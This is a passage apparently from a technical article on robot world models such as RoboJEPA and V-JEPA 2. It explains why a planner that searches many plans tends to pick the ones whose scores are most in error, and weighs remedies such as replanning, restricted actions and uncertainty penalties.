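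*RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, October 2026) describes a larger successor to V-JEPA 2, trained on 6,692 hours of recorded robot activity, or 15,022 hours of video when each camera is counted separately. The largest model has 8 billion parameters and starts from an improved version of the V-JEPA 2 network. Given only a picture of the final result, it grasped an object in 67% of attempts, lifted one in 50%, and picked one up and placed it elsewhere in 27%. The last figure isn't comparable with V-JEPA 2's, because V-JEPA 2 also received pictures of intermediate steps.

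An imitation model that follows written instructions did better at pick-and-place, succeeding 53% of the time, but it never succeeded at lifting. Zholus and colleagues suspect this is because the word "lift" is rare in its robot training data, which consist mostly of pick-and-place tasks. Their own planner receives a picture instead of a word, so it doesn't depend on how often the word appears. They caution that the two systems also differ in other ways.

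A world model that predicts many steps ahead uses its own predictions as inputs, so small errors can soon lead it into states unlike any in its training data. In one simulated task, a robot arm had to go around a kitchen appliance. Models trained to predict only two steps ahead on their own outputs didn't improve reliably with size. When the final stage of training extended this to ten steps, larger models did clearly better, but small ones still left the arm stuck on the wrong side.

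More training of the same kind seems unlikely to remove the remaining errors. The curve that Zholus and colleagues fitted suggests that the original models were already close to the lowest prediction error they could reach with that data and training method. Training the models to make longer predictions lowered that limit. *V-JEPA Policy* (2026) tries another change, training the model's predictor on ordinary video as well, before any robot training.

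### Why planning makes errors worse

A model's accuracy on a typical plan can mislead about how well a planner will do, because the planner picks the plan with the highest score. Suppose it compares 100 plans of equal true value, and the model's score for each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The scores are right on average, but the highest one is too high by about 2.5. With 10,000 plans, it is too high by about 3.9.

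If some plans really are better than others, searching through more plans also helps find the better ones. Suppose the true values vary as much as the errors, each with a standard deviation of 1. The plan with the highest of 100 scores will then be a good one, but its score will average about 3.5, and half of that will be error.

A more serious problem arises when the model predicts the outcomes of some plans less accurately than others. Suppose 90 plans resemble the training data and have errors with a standard deviation of 1, while 10 are unfamiliar and have errors with a standard deviation of 3. If all 100 are equally good, one of the 10 unfamiliar plans will have the highest score about 89% of the time. The planner therefore tends to choose plans whose outcomes the model predicts least accurately.

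In *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, Zhang and Li (2026) tested two published world models that plan in much the same way as V-JEPA 2. They carried out the plans that the planners had considered in simulation and compared the results with the models' scores. In one task, the planner had to move a ball through a maze. After a short search, at least one of the final plans succeeded in 90% of cases, but the highest-scoring plan succeeded in only 56%.

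A longer search raised the success rate of the top plan to 76%, but a plan picked at random from the final group succeeded 77% of the time. The search had repeatedly discarded low-scoring plans. The remaining plans were similar, and the model's scores no longer distinguished the better ones from the worse.

Longer searches still improved the results overall. In a task where the planner had to push a block into place, they raised the success rate from 12.5% to 67%. So in these tests, finding better plans helped more than errors in the scores hurt. But the tasks were close to the models' training data, so the results don't show how a longer search would perform with unfamiliar actions.

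Better predictions would not always fix the scores. When Zhang and Li scored the maze plans by the images they actually led to, instead of the predicted ones, almost all of the ranking error disappeared, but doing the same in the block task barely changed the error. The problem there was how the planner measured the distance to the goal. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) points out that such a measure can leave out details that matter for the task.

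### Remedies and their cost

The easiest remedy is to plan again after every step. In the maze task, this raised success from 77% to 91%, because the planner could use the ball's actual position to correct the ball's course. Replanning works when mistakes are small and reversible, but if a city leaves its pumps off during a heavy storm, the streets will have flooded by the time it changes its plan the next morning.

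Another remedy is to restrict the planner to actions like those in the training data. Assran and colleagues limited planning with V-JEPA 2 to movements of up to about 13 cm, because longer ones were rare in the model's training data. As a result, the planner can't use a longer movement even when it would be the best choice.

Planners can also be pessimistic, which means subtracting from each plan's score a penalty that grows with the model's uncertainty about that plan. In the example with 10 unfamiliar plans, a penalty of twice the standard deviation of the plan's error lowers the chance that the planner chooses an unfamiliar plan from 89% to about 15%. Madapathi suggests that uncertainty estimates and safety margins of this kind would have helped the planners in that study, which had neither.

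But some unfamiliar plans are good. Suppose one of the 10 is better than all the others by 3. The planner would choose that plan about a third of the time without the penalty, but only about 12% of the time with the penalty. A planner may therefore need to run occasional experiments to find out which of its penalties are too large.

Pessimism also depends on a good estimate of the model's uncertainty. A common method is to train several copies of the model on different samples of the data and measure how much their predictions differ. These differences can reveal a lack of data, but not a hidden cause. Copies trained on different samples of the flood log would all give nearly the same two forecasts, so a pessimistic planner would find very little uncertainty and switch the pumps off.
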